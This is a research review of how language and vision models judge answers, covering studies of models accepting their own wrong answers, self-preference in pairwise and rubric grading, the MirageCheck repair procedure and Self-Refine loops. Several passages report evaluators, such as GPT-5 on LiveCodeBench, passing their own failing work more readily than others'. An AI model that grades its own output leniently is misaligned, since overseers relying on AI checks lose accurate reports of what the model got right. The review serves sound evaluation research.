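The size of this effect depends on how often the models fail together. In VeriMap there were about 4.4 wrong answers per question, so if each model answered each question once, at least two-thirds of the other models' errors were on questions that the evaluator had also failed. Suppose an evaluator ignores who wrote an answer, and accepts 75% of wrong answers on questions it failed and 25% on questions it got right. It accepts 75% of its own errors but only 58% of other models' errors (2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 25%). The odds are 3 and 1.4, so the odds ratio is 2.1 even though the evaluator doesn't favour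 its own work. Lingshu and Phi-4 had odds ratios of 2.3 and 2.4.

If the same evaluator rejected every wrong answer on the questions it got right, the ratio would reach 3. The ratios for Gemma and MedGemma are well above 3, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The comparison is rough because VeriMap's regression also adjusts for individual questions, which makes its odds ratios larger than ratios calculated directly from acceptance rates.

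That adjustment deals with part of the objection. The regression formula in the appendix to *Verification Mirage* has terms for the evaluator, the generator, the dataset and the own-model effect, and random intercepts for each question, each input and each question-evaluator pair. A random intercept is an adjustment that the regression estimates for one group of observations and pulls towards the average when the group is small. The intercept for the question-evaluator pair can absorb an evaluator's tendency to accept any wrong answer on a question that is too hard for it.

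The intercept for each pair of evaluator and question can't absorb all of the effect of the evaluator failing the question. Each pair contributes at most six verdicts, so the regression pulls its intercept strongly towards the average. The method also assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to the other terms, but here they are related by construction, because an evaluator has a wrong answer of its own only on questions it failed. Some of the effect therefore ends up in the own-model ratio. The formula has no term for whether the evaluator answered the question correctly, and Jin and colleagues don't report an analysis limited to questions that the evaluator failed, though their data would allow one.

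The experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has the same weakness. A model's own correct answers all come from questions it could answer, whereas other models' correct answers may come from questions that the model got wrong, where it is likely to reject the right answer. This inflates its apparent preference for its own correct answers too. Subtracting one preference from the other may cancel some of the bias, but the two biases need not be equal.

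Even a comparison within failed questions would not rule out shared ignorance, as in the earlier example of Sydney and Melbourne. To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher would have to compare the evaluator's verdicts on two wrong answers that mean the same thing, one its own and one from another model. Jin and colleagues accept that their result doesn't identify the mechanism, and they list shared blind spots and answer style among the possible causes.

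When a model checks its own work, every error it could catch comes from a question it failed, as in VeriMap. This selection needs no correction if the aim is to decide whether a model should check its own work, because it is part of the disadvantage of self-checking. But the odds ratios should be treated as upper estimates of how much models favour their own answers because they wrote them.

### Does the evaluator look at the image again?

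The false acceptances could also occur because the evaluator ignores the image or because the proposed answer misleads it. Jin and colleagues tested each explanation with a probe.

One test of whether verdicts depended on the image replaced it with the most similar other image from the same dataset and type of task, and kept the question and answer. After the swap, 66.4% of the false acceptances remained, compared with 70.4% of the acceptances of correct answers. (An appendix gives 74.3% and 79.6% for a sample of 3,000 cases and doesn't explain the difference.) The image did affect the verdicts, since about a third of the acceptances changed. But the swap removed right and wrong acceptances at nearly the same rate, so seeing the correct image gave the models little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The test is crude because the most similar image may show the same disease.

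To test the influence of the proposed answer, the researchers had each model answer the question again without seeing that answer. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, so hiding the earlier answer did not remove most errors. When the researchers accepted an answer if the second attempt agreed with it, 83% to 95% of wrong answers passed, depending on the dataset, which is worse than asking the models for a verdict directly.

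The second probe also bears on authorship, because a model that gives the same wrong answer nearly four times in five may accept that answer without recognising the writing as its own.

In one experiment on 40 images, five of the models judged claims such as whether a marked box lay left or right of the image's centre. Without extra information, they were correct in 48% of attempts. When the prompt included the box's horizontal position, which settles the question, they were correct in 57%. When it included the vertical position, which is irrelevant, they were correct in 44%. The researchers take this as evidence that a check needs information that separates the candidate from its alternatives. But an evaluator that still fails in 43% of attempts when given the deciding number is weak regardless of who wrote the answer.

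### Five rounds of feedback

A false acceptance does more damage when a program uses it as feedback. Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question, judge its answer in a fresh context, and then answer again with the verdict and explanation in its prompt, for up to five turns. They ran this loop on 200 questions for each combination of model and dataset, or 6,000 in all.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were wrong and accepted when the loop ended, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it asked for "a corrected answer" after reporting the verdict, even when the verdict was approval.

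Phi-4 accepted 46% of its own wrong answers in a single check. With five independent checks, it would accept a wrong answer at least once about 96% of the time, but in the loop it did so 64% to 86% of the time, depending on the dataset. This suggests that it rejected some wrong answers on every turn and accepted others repeatedly, as one would expect of an evaluator with a blind spot.

### MirageCheck, a repair within the same model

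Based on the probes, Jin and colleagues developed a procedure called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout and no outside information. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted.

Suppose a model is asked what abnormality a chest X-ray shows, answers "pneumothorax" (air around the lung), and accepts that answer. MirageCheck first has the model answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. Suppose it now says "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). Three stages follow, each in a fresh context.

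- **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question whose answer would separate them, such as whether the abnormal area is darker or brighter than the lung beside it.
- **Measure.** The model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what it observes, for instance that the area is brighter.
- **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. Air looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks bright, so it should pick the effusion.

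If the model picks the original answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the program revokes it. The second answer only defines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

Averaged over the six models, the method cut false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8% and raised balanced accuracy from 55.2% to 59.8%, but the models remained poor evaluators. The strongest rival method, which has the model describe the evidence before it sees the candidate, had 59.4% false acceptance and 57.3% balanced accuracy. The paper's headline result, a reduction of 14.6 points in false acceptance compared with that rival, matches these averages. Its results by dataset give a larger reduction of 19.4 points, and Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

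MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers. The averages imply that the models rejected about 19% of correct answers under the plain check and about 36% with MirageCheck. If the generator is right 41% of the time, an accepted answer is right about 44% of the time under the plain check and about 50% of the time with MirageCheck.

Any method that rejects more answers will accept fewer wrong ones, so the researchers compared their method with simpler ways of rejecting more answers. The table shows their results on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets.

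| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Plain verdict, with some acceptances revoked at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Acceptance revoked if a second attempt gives a different answer | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

The random control adds little, because random revocation always moves balanced accuracy towards 50% when the plain verdict is better than chance. The figures also suggest that the control revoked far fewer acceptances than MirageCheck did, although the researchers describe the two as matched. The comparison with the second attempt is more useful, because it shows that disagreement alone provides only part of the gain. How MirageCheck gets the rest is unclear. It revokes more than a third of the false acceptances overall, but a second attempt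 usually repeats the error, which should leave MirageCheck nothing to contrast. Perhaps answers that are compatible in meaning still differ enough in detail for the model to write a test.

The procedure also uses about nine requests per answer on the two datasets where the researchers recorded the full count. To test whether extra requests alone would help, they took the majority of nine plain verdicts. On the cases where every method returned a verdict, the majority accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. But the nine verdicts came from a deterministic setting, in which a model gives nearly the same output each time, so the majority vote had little chance to improve on a single verdict.

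In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false acceptance from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 41.2% for the first drafts. The better check stopped the loop from lowering accuracy, but returning the first draft would have been about as accurate. MedGemma, the model with the largest own-error ratio, accepted more wrong answers with MirageCheck than without it on three of the five datasets.

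### Text models and the strength of the generator

Studies of text models use the same kind of grid on a wider range of tasks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual recall. They compared how often each of the 21 models that were trained further after learning to predict text accepted wrong answers from itself, from other models in its family, and from models in other families.

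Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of their family's, but slightly fewer of other families'. Lu and colleagues read this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the model's own reasoning. Differences in which questions each model gets wrong could also produce this pattern without any such bias. As a model improves, its remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for it, so it is likely to fail when checking those answers too. It can also answer more of the questions that other families get wrong. The averages don't match the models question by question, so they can't separate the two explanations.

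The problem is worse with models that check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A wrong answer from a model that does this has often already passed the model's own informal check. Many of the easy errors have therefore been removed before the evaluator starts, so checking again helps little.

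The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using numerical summaries of the text. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. This result is consistent with a bias towards familiar reasoning, but also with the simpler explanation that similar models reach the same wrong conclusions and evaluators accept conclusions they share.

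Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose questions more carefully in *Variation in Verification*. Fifteen models each answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times per problem, then judged their own and each other's answers. To compare how well the models caught errors, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, though one wrong answer in 64 attempts doesn't mean that a model can't solve the problem.

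Weaker generators' errors were much easier to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all evaluators. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, while stronger models' errors tended to occur within a consistent argument. VeriMap's regression includes generator terms to remove this effect, which could otherwise make a weak model seem unusually likely to reject its own errors.

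The results on difficulty complicate the objection about which questions the errors come from. Evaluators rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but their success at catching wrong answers didn't change consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the candidate. On hard problems their own solution is often wrong, so they reject correct answers.

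An evaluator that works this way would also reject a wrong candidate when its own solution is wrong in a different way, so it would accept wrong candidates mainly when they match its own solution. The 79.0% figure from VeriMap suggests that the model's own earlier answer is the candidate most likely to match. On this account, when the evaluator gets a question wrong, it accepts one particular wrong answer, usually its own, and own-error dependence comes from shared ignorance.

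### Larger models checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify*, a benchmark by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses the largest models in this group of tests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of 2025, wrote step-by-step proofs for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one.

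The models were much better evaluators than the small vision models, though the tasks aren't comparable. Across all the proofs, GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, and Claude accepted 56%. On most problems, the share of its own steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The two shares would be equal if a model approved every step, so this is modest evidence that the models' checks of their own work were informative.

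Of the three models, only Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own proofs. Claude caught its own errors more easily than the other models' errors, and was generally poor at finding mistakes in the stronger models' proofs. GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's proofs.

Pandit and colleagues connect Gemini's result with earlier findings that language models struggle to correct their own mistakes. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may be harder for any evaluator to catch. Claude's results fit this explanation, because its proofs were the weakest, with only 4 of 72 correct throughout, and all three evaluators caught its errors most easily.

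Gemini did show a different sign of leniency towards its own work. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini may prefer its own style, or it may have found arguments easier to follow when it could have produced them itself.

Three models are too few to settle the question with a regression like VeriMap's. The regression would have to estimate eight numbers (an overall rate, the differences in leniency and plausibility, and an own-model effect for each model) from only nine combinations of generator and evaluator, leaving one degree of freedom to test the fit. Many of the 1,860 steps also come from the same proofs, and missing the first error can lead an evaluator to approve every later step that depends on it. The data therefore contain far fewer than 1,860 independent observations.

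## Experiments on whether models prefer their own output

VeriMap's evaluators judged one wrong answer at a time, but most experiments on self-preference use a paired choice. The evaluator sees a question and two unsigned answers, one of which it wrote, and picks the one it judges better. Researchers usually show each pair twice with the order swapped, because many models tend to favor either the first answer or the second. They then count how often the evaluator picks its own answer. If they can read the probabilities the evaluator assigned to each choice, they average the probability it gave to its own answer.

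### Why a model may rightly vote for itself

A strong model's answers are often better than its rival's, so a high count of votes for its own answers is not evidence of bias. To tell which votes were deserved, researchers need an outside standard, such as an answer key, unit tests, human readers or a panel of models that wrote neither answer.

Suppose an evaluator's answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. If it picks its own answer in 95% of those 70 pairs and in 40% of the other 30, it picks its own answer 66.5 + 12 = 78.5 times, which is 8.5 more than it should. This excess is the 12 pairs where it wrongly picks its own answer minus the 3.5 where it wrongly picks the other one. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, an evaluator that makes many of both can appear unbiased. Later studies therefore concentrate on pairs where the evaluator's answer is worse, so every vote for its own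 answer is a mistake.

The findings depend heavily on the standard used to judge self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, concluded that strong evaluators' preference for their own answers is mostly justified on tasks with checkable answers, because those answers are correct.

### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries of news articles. They measured how strongly each model preferred its own summaries and how well it could tell them from others. Better recognition went with stronger preference. Many researchers took this as a sign that models know which text is theirs and reward it. The correlation could also have a more ordinary cause, since a distinctive style would be easier to recognise and easier to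 like.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed an explanation for self-preference that doesn't require a model to recognize its own output. It is based on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens, so if each token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. The paper found that evaluators gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model's preference for its own work is one case of a preference for familiar text.

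If a model prefers its own output because it recognizes it, another author's text should get no bonus, however familiar it reads, whereas if familiarity causes the preference, text from a closely related model should get nearly the same bonus as the model's own. Both explanations apply only if the preference exists.

### Replacing the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's

An evaluator that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers solves it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it doesn't favour its own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this guessing.

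The researchers began with questions on which the evaluator's answer lost to a reference answer from another model, such as a mathematics problem that the reference got right and the evaluator got wrong. They recorded the probability that the evaluator voted for its own answer, averaged over both orders of the two answers. Then they replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the same reference, and recorded the probability that the evaluator voted for the replacement. If several models had failed the question, they averaged over all of them. The difference between the two probabilities is the part of the vote that depends on who wrote the losing answer. They used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

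Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 54 combinations of evaluator and dataset. The tasks included mathematics, coding, multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), general instructions (AlpacaEval) and news summaries. The table shows some of the results. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

| Evaluator and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
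|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, coding | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The raw rate at which a model votes for its own losing answers is a poor measure of self-preference. On coding, the smallest Qwen model voted for its own losing programs twice as often as the largest did, but it voted for other models' losing programs about as often as its own. The largest had one of the lower raw rates but the biggest gap between its rate for its own losing programs and its rate for other models'.

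The difference was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations and zero or negative in 21. The paper reports that evaluator quality accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, which is the average fall from the second column to the last over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. Including the four summary tests raises the average to 93.5%. So if every vote an evaluator casts for its own losing answer counts as self-preference, about nine-tenths of it disappears, because the evaluator would have voted for another model's losing answer nearly as often.

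The average covers two quite different groups. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the excess averaged about 10 points, a quarter of the raw rate. A large percentage fall can also leave a substantial effect. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the control removed 63% of the raw rate, but a vote of 54.1% against 34.1% still gives an odds ratio of about 2.3, close to the smallest own-error ratios in VeriMap. This estimate comes from only 20 questions, because the model got few wrong.

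### Why the larger models keep an excess

The excess was clearest in larger models and in open-ended tasks. All six tests on translation and truthfulness remained significant. Larger models may show a clearer excess partly because their mistakes are more plausible. Some of the replacement answers came from weaker models, so the evaluator may prefer its own wrong answer because it is better argued.

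The appendix to Roytburg and colleagues' paper reports two checks. One kept only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the evaluator. The other kept only the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the evaluator's. The table gives the difference in points for three of the most capable evaluators, averaged over mathematics, coding and MMLU, with standard errors in brackets.

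| Evaluator | All replacements | Same wrong answer | Two models of closest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

Of the tests in these studies, the same-answer check comes closest to isolating authorship. If both texts conclude "15", a mistaken belief that the answer is 15 can't explain a preference between them. The three models still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points. The other eight evaluators showed no excess preference for their own version.

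In the ability check, by contrast, the excess fell to between 2 and 8 points when the replacements came from models of similar ability, and only Qwen2.5-72B's was more than two standard errors above zero. Some of strong models' apparent preference for their own output is therefore probably a response to better-argued mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues didn't apply both filters at once, which would be the most informative comparison. They describe the checks as consistent with their main results, but for most models the appendix figures for all replacements are lower than the main tables imply, and they don't explain why, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes.

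GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of self-preference, voting for their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the time and for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. The other summaries shown to GPT-4 came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, but two losing summaries can still differ in quality, so GPT-4 may have been responding to better writing. The rerun tests only the assumption that models prefer their own inferior work, not Panickssery and colleagues' link between recognition and preference.

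Asking the evaluator to reason before voting did not reliably help. On MMLU, the raw rate of votes for its own wrong answer rose for four of five models, but the difference from the replacements fell for all five. On mathematics, the difference rose for three of the five. These comparisons are rough because the sets of questions with and without reasoning varied in size.

### A shared taste for model-written text

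An evaluator can also prefer model-written text in general, including its own. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, and for each type of item, every model judged descriptions by all five, including its own. Every evaluator chose the model-written product descriptions more often than human readers did.

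In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the evaluator-by-generator grids from 21,828 published choices and reanalysed them to test whether evaluators gave their own model's text an extra premium. For each cell, he adjusted for how much evaluators overall favoured the generator's text and how much the evaluator favoured model text in general. The own-model premium is what remains on the diagonal, where a model judges its own text. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others.

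| Items | Own text chosen over the human text | Other models' text chosen over the human text | Premium (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

The combined premium, +0.019 as a share, is not distinguishable from zero. Żatuchin tested this by shuffling which evaluator counted as "self" for each generator. Of the 120 possible assignments with five models, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the observed one.

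The models' shared preference for LLM-written text is much larger than any preference for their own. All five evaluators preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, and people chose them 29% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same developer, showed no additional preference for each other's text.

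The analysis allows for the fact that results varied between cells much more than they would if every choice were independent. A regression that assumed independence gave the own-model effect a z-score of 3.9, which overstates its significance. When Laurito and colleagues ran one cell three times, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Order effects were also large. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the pairs containing its own product descriptions by position alone, which made it look as if it disliked its own text by 19.5 points. On the pairs it decided by content, it favored its own text by 1.9 points.

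With this design, Żatuchin would probably have detected a combined premium of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The evaluators compared model text with human text, never their own text with another model's, so the study could have missed a premium that appears only in direct comparisons between models. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares as a competing interest that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

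### Why an older grid gave the opposite result

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a 4 × 4 grid that seems to show strong self-preference. Four models answered questions after reading two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one generated by a model, and the researchers measured how far each reader leaned towards the generated passage. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to the grid and found an own-model premium of +0.148, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.296. The p-value was 0.042, the smallest possible because four models can be relabelled in only 24 ways.

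The experiment included two pairs of related models, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. When models read their own passages, the average score was 0.595, compared with 0.555 for passages from a related model and 0.393 for passages from the other family. Similarity within a model family could therefore explain most of the advantage of a model's own passages.

The passages also reflected the generators' beliefs. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will write a passage supporting Sydney, and will later choose that passage over a retrieved one about Canberra because it still has that belief. Laurito and colleagues' descriptions, by contrast, covered the same item using the same facts, so the evaluators had no factual dispute to settle. Żatuchin concludes that the two grids measure different things. The older one is better evidence of shared ignorance, or at least shared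 belief, than of a preference for an author.

### Self-preference that survives controls

The strongest evidence that self-preference should not be dismissed comes from grading with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and each other's outputs on three benchmarks. In two of them, a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests. The researchers measured how often each evaluator passed criteria that an output had failed, then divided the rate for the evaluator's own outputs by the average rate for outputs from unrelated model families.

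On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. The results on LiveCodeBench were much more uneven.

| Evaluator | Own failed tests marked as passed | Other families' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
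| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 made few mistakes, and those it made were hard for all the evaluators to spot. To control for this difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 evaluators had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they highlighted and was zero in the easiest group. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

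They also restricted the comparison to tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 7.1 times as likely to pass its own program as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. This rules out the objection that the other models' errors came from questions the evaluator could answer. Jin and colleagues did not report this check for VeriMap.

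The experiment doesn't rule out shared ignorance, because GPT-5 may misread a problem when grading the same way it did when writing its program. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual tests as if they were independent. Each problem has about 32 tests, and misjudging a single program can produce dozens of false acceptances.

Pombal and colleagues tested both of the 2024 explanations on the nine open-weight evaluators. To test recognition, they asked each evaluator whether it had written each output, then grouped the outputs it had actually written by its answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the evaluator said it had written and 0.72 for those it said it had not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (1.01 against 0.78), and on IFEval the intervals overlapped (1.16 against 1.09).

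These results agree with Panickssery and colleagues' finding, but they don't establish the direction of causation. A model might claim a program as its own because the program looks correct, and pass the tests for the same reason, without knowing who wrote it. Żatuchin also cites Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent ability in models to recognise their own text.

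One experiment controlled for familiarity by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the LiveCodeBench result, though the test is coarse. Nearly all of an evaluator's own outputs fall in this quarter, and they may still be more familiar to it than the others there.

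HealthBench has subjective criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the standard. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of over 4 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reorder closely matched models. When a response failed a criterion under this standard, the two Llama 4 models passed it 20% to 30% less often if the response was their own than if it came from another family. The vote included models from every family, so it may hide some self-preference. When the researchers left each evaluator out of the vote it was compared against, the ratio between these two pass rates rose from 1.00 to 1.30 for GPT-oss-120B.

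On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when evaluators compared two outputs directly than when they graded each against the rubric. More reasoning effort didn't reduce it. With more effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. An evaluator's ratio can rise even as its accuracy improves if it becomes stricter with other models' work faster than with its own.

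### Evaluators that mark themselves down

The direction of self-preference varies between models even when the answers are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 general requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often an evaluator chose its own answer each time, whether it was shown first or second. They then subtracted a baseline from pairs that didn't include the evaluator's own answers.

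Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Stronger models did not tend to be fairer.

Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, although they say it does. They designate one of two answers by other models and count how often the evaluator picks it in both orders. Either answer could have been the designated one, so the expected result is half the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the same answer in both orders, however attractive it finds its own style. If all 20 models liked LongCat's formatting, LongCat would still show a large bias towards itself. Having every model judge the same pairs, as in Żatuchin's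 analysis, would separate a shared taste from a model's preference for its own output.

### When every candidate has the same author

In ordinary self-scored search, the evaluator wrote every candidate it scores, so a fixed preference for its own text over other authors' text can't change the ranking. If it adds 2 points to everything it wrote, candidates that deserved 5 and 7 get 7 and 9, and the search keeps the same one. This holds for both Żatuchin's 1.9 points and the 23 points Roytburg and colleagues found for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

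The bonus a model gives its own text can still matter when a program compares a score with a fixed threshold, as depth-first search does, or stops revising once the evaluator accepts the result. In these cases the bonus lets more bad candidates through, just as general leniency would. Some prompts may increase it by telling the model that it is looking at its own earlier answer. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Chae and colleagues in which the label "self" alone changed scores.

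Leniency can also spoil a ranking if the scale has a maximum score. On a scale of 1 to 10, an evaluator that adds 3 points to every score gives 10 to candidates that deserved 8 and 9. The program then has to choose between them at random or by generation order.

One model's samples differ in perplexity, so an evaluator's preference for familiar text directly changes their ranking. The reasoning that the generator produces most readily tends to be the most familiar to the evaluator. Suppose a rare correct solution deserves a score of 7 and a common wrong one deserves 6. If familiarity adds 2 points to the common solution only, the wrong solution wins by 8 to 7. The evaluator then does roughly the same thing as choosing the most frequent answer, and fails on the same problems. Pombal and colleagues matched perplexity between authors, not among one model's samples, so the size of this effect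 in self-scored search remains to be measured.

Shared ignorance changes the ranking too, because it favours whichever candidates agree with the model's mistaken belief. The relevant measurement is how often an evaluator accepts its own wrong candidates, regardless of how it treats other models' candidates. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had by far the largest self-preference ratio in the table, but it accepted 38% of its own programs that failed the tests, while Llama 4 Scout, with a ratio close to 1, accepted 79%. By that measure, GPT-5 would be the safer judge of its own programs. A good judge also has to accept programs that work. Qwen3-235B accepted only 6% of its own failing programs, but just 65% of all its verdicts on the benchmark were right, so it must have rejected many working programs.

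Authorship affects the ranking when a search mixes candidates from different sources. For example, two models may propose steps and one of them scores every step, or a program may compare a model's draft with a person's answer or a retrieved passage. A preference of 10 or 20 points could then decide which candidate the search keeps. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference with direct comparison than with a rubric, so direct comparison is the riskier format for a mixed pool.

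## Repeated self-refinement and self-correction

In a refinement loop, a false acceptance leaves an error in place, and a false rejection can make the model replace a right answer with a wrong one. Each extra round is another chance for either mistake.

### What Self-Refine improved

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested self-refinement on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The feedback prompt asked for specific advice, such as replacing a slow loop in code with the formula n(n + 1)/2, and each revision prompt contained all the earlier drafts and feedback. The process ran for up to four rounds and returned the last version. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

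| Task | Measure | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a text's sentiment | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
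| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Across all tasks and models, refinement raised scores by about 20 points on average, but that average mixes very different measures. In the conversation task, each version's score is the share of comparisons it won, so the two scores add up to 100 and would both be 50 if the judge saw no difference. The 49-point gain therefore means that the refined reply won about three times in four.

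Self-refinement barely improved mathematics performance for any of the three models. ChatGPT found no errors in 94% of its solutions, although only 74.8% were correct. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, it must have approved at least 76% of its wrong solutions. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, so the model could fix some mistakes that it had failed to notice.

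### The reply from Huang and colleagues

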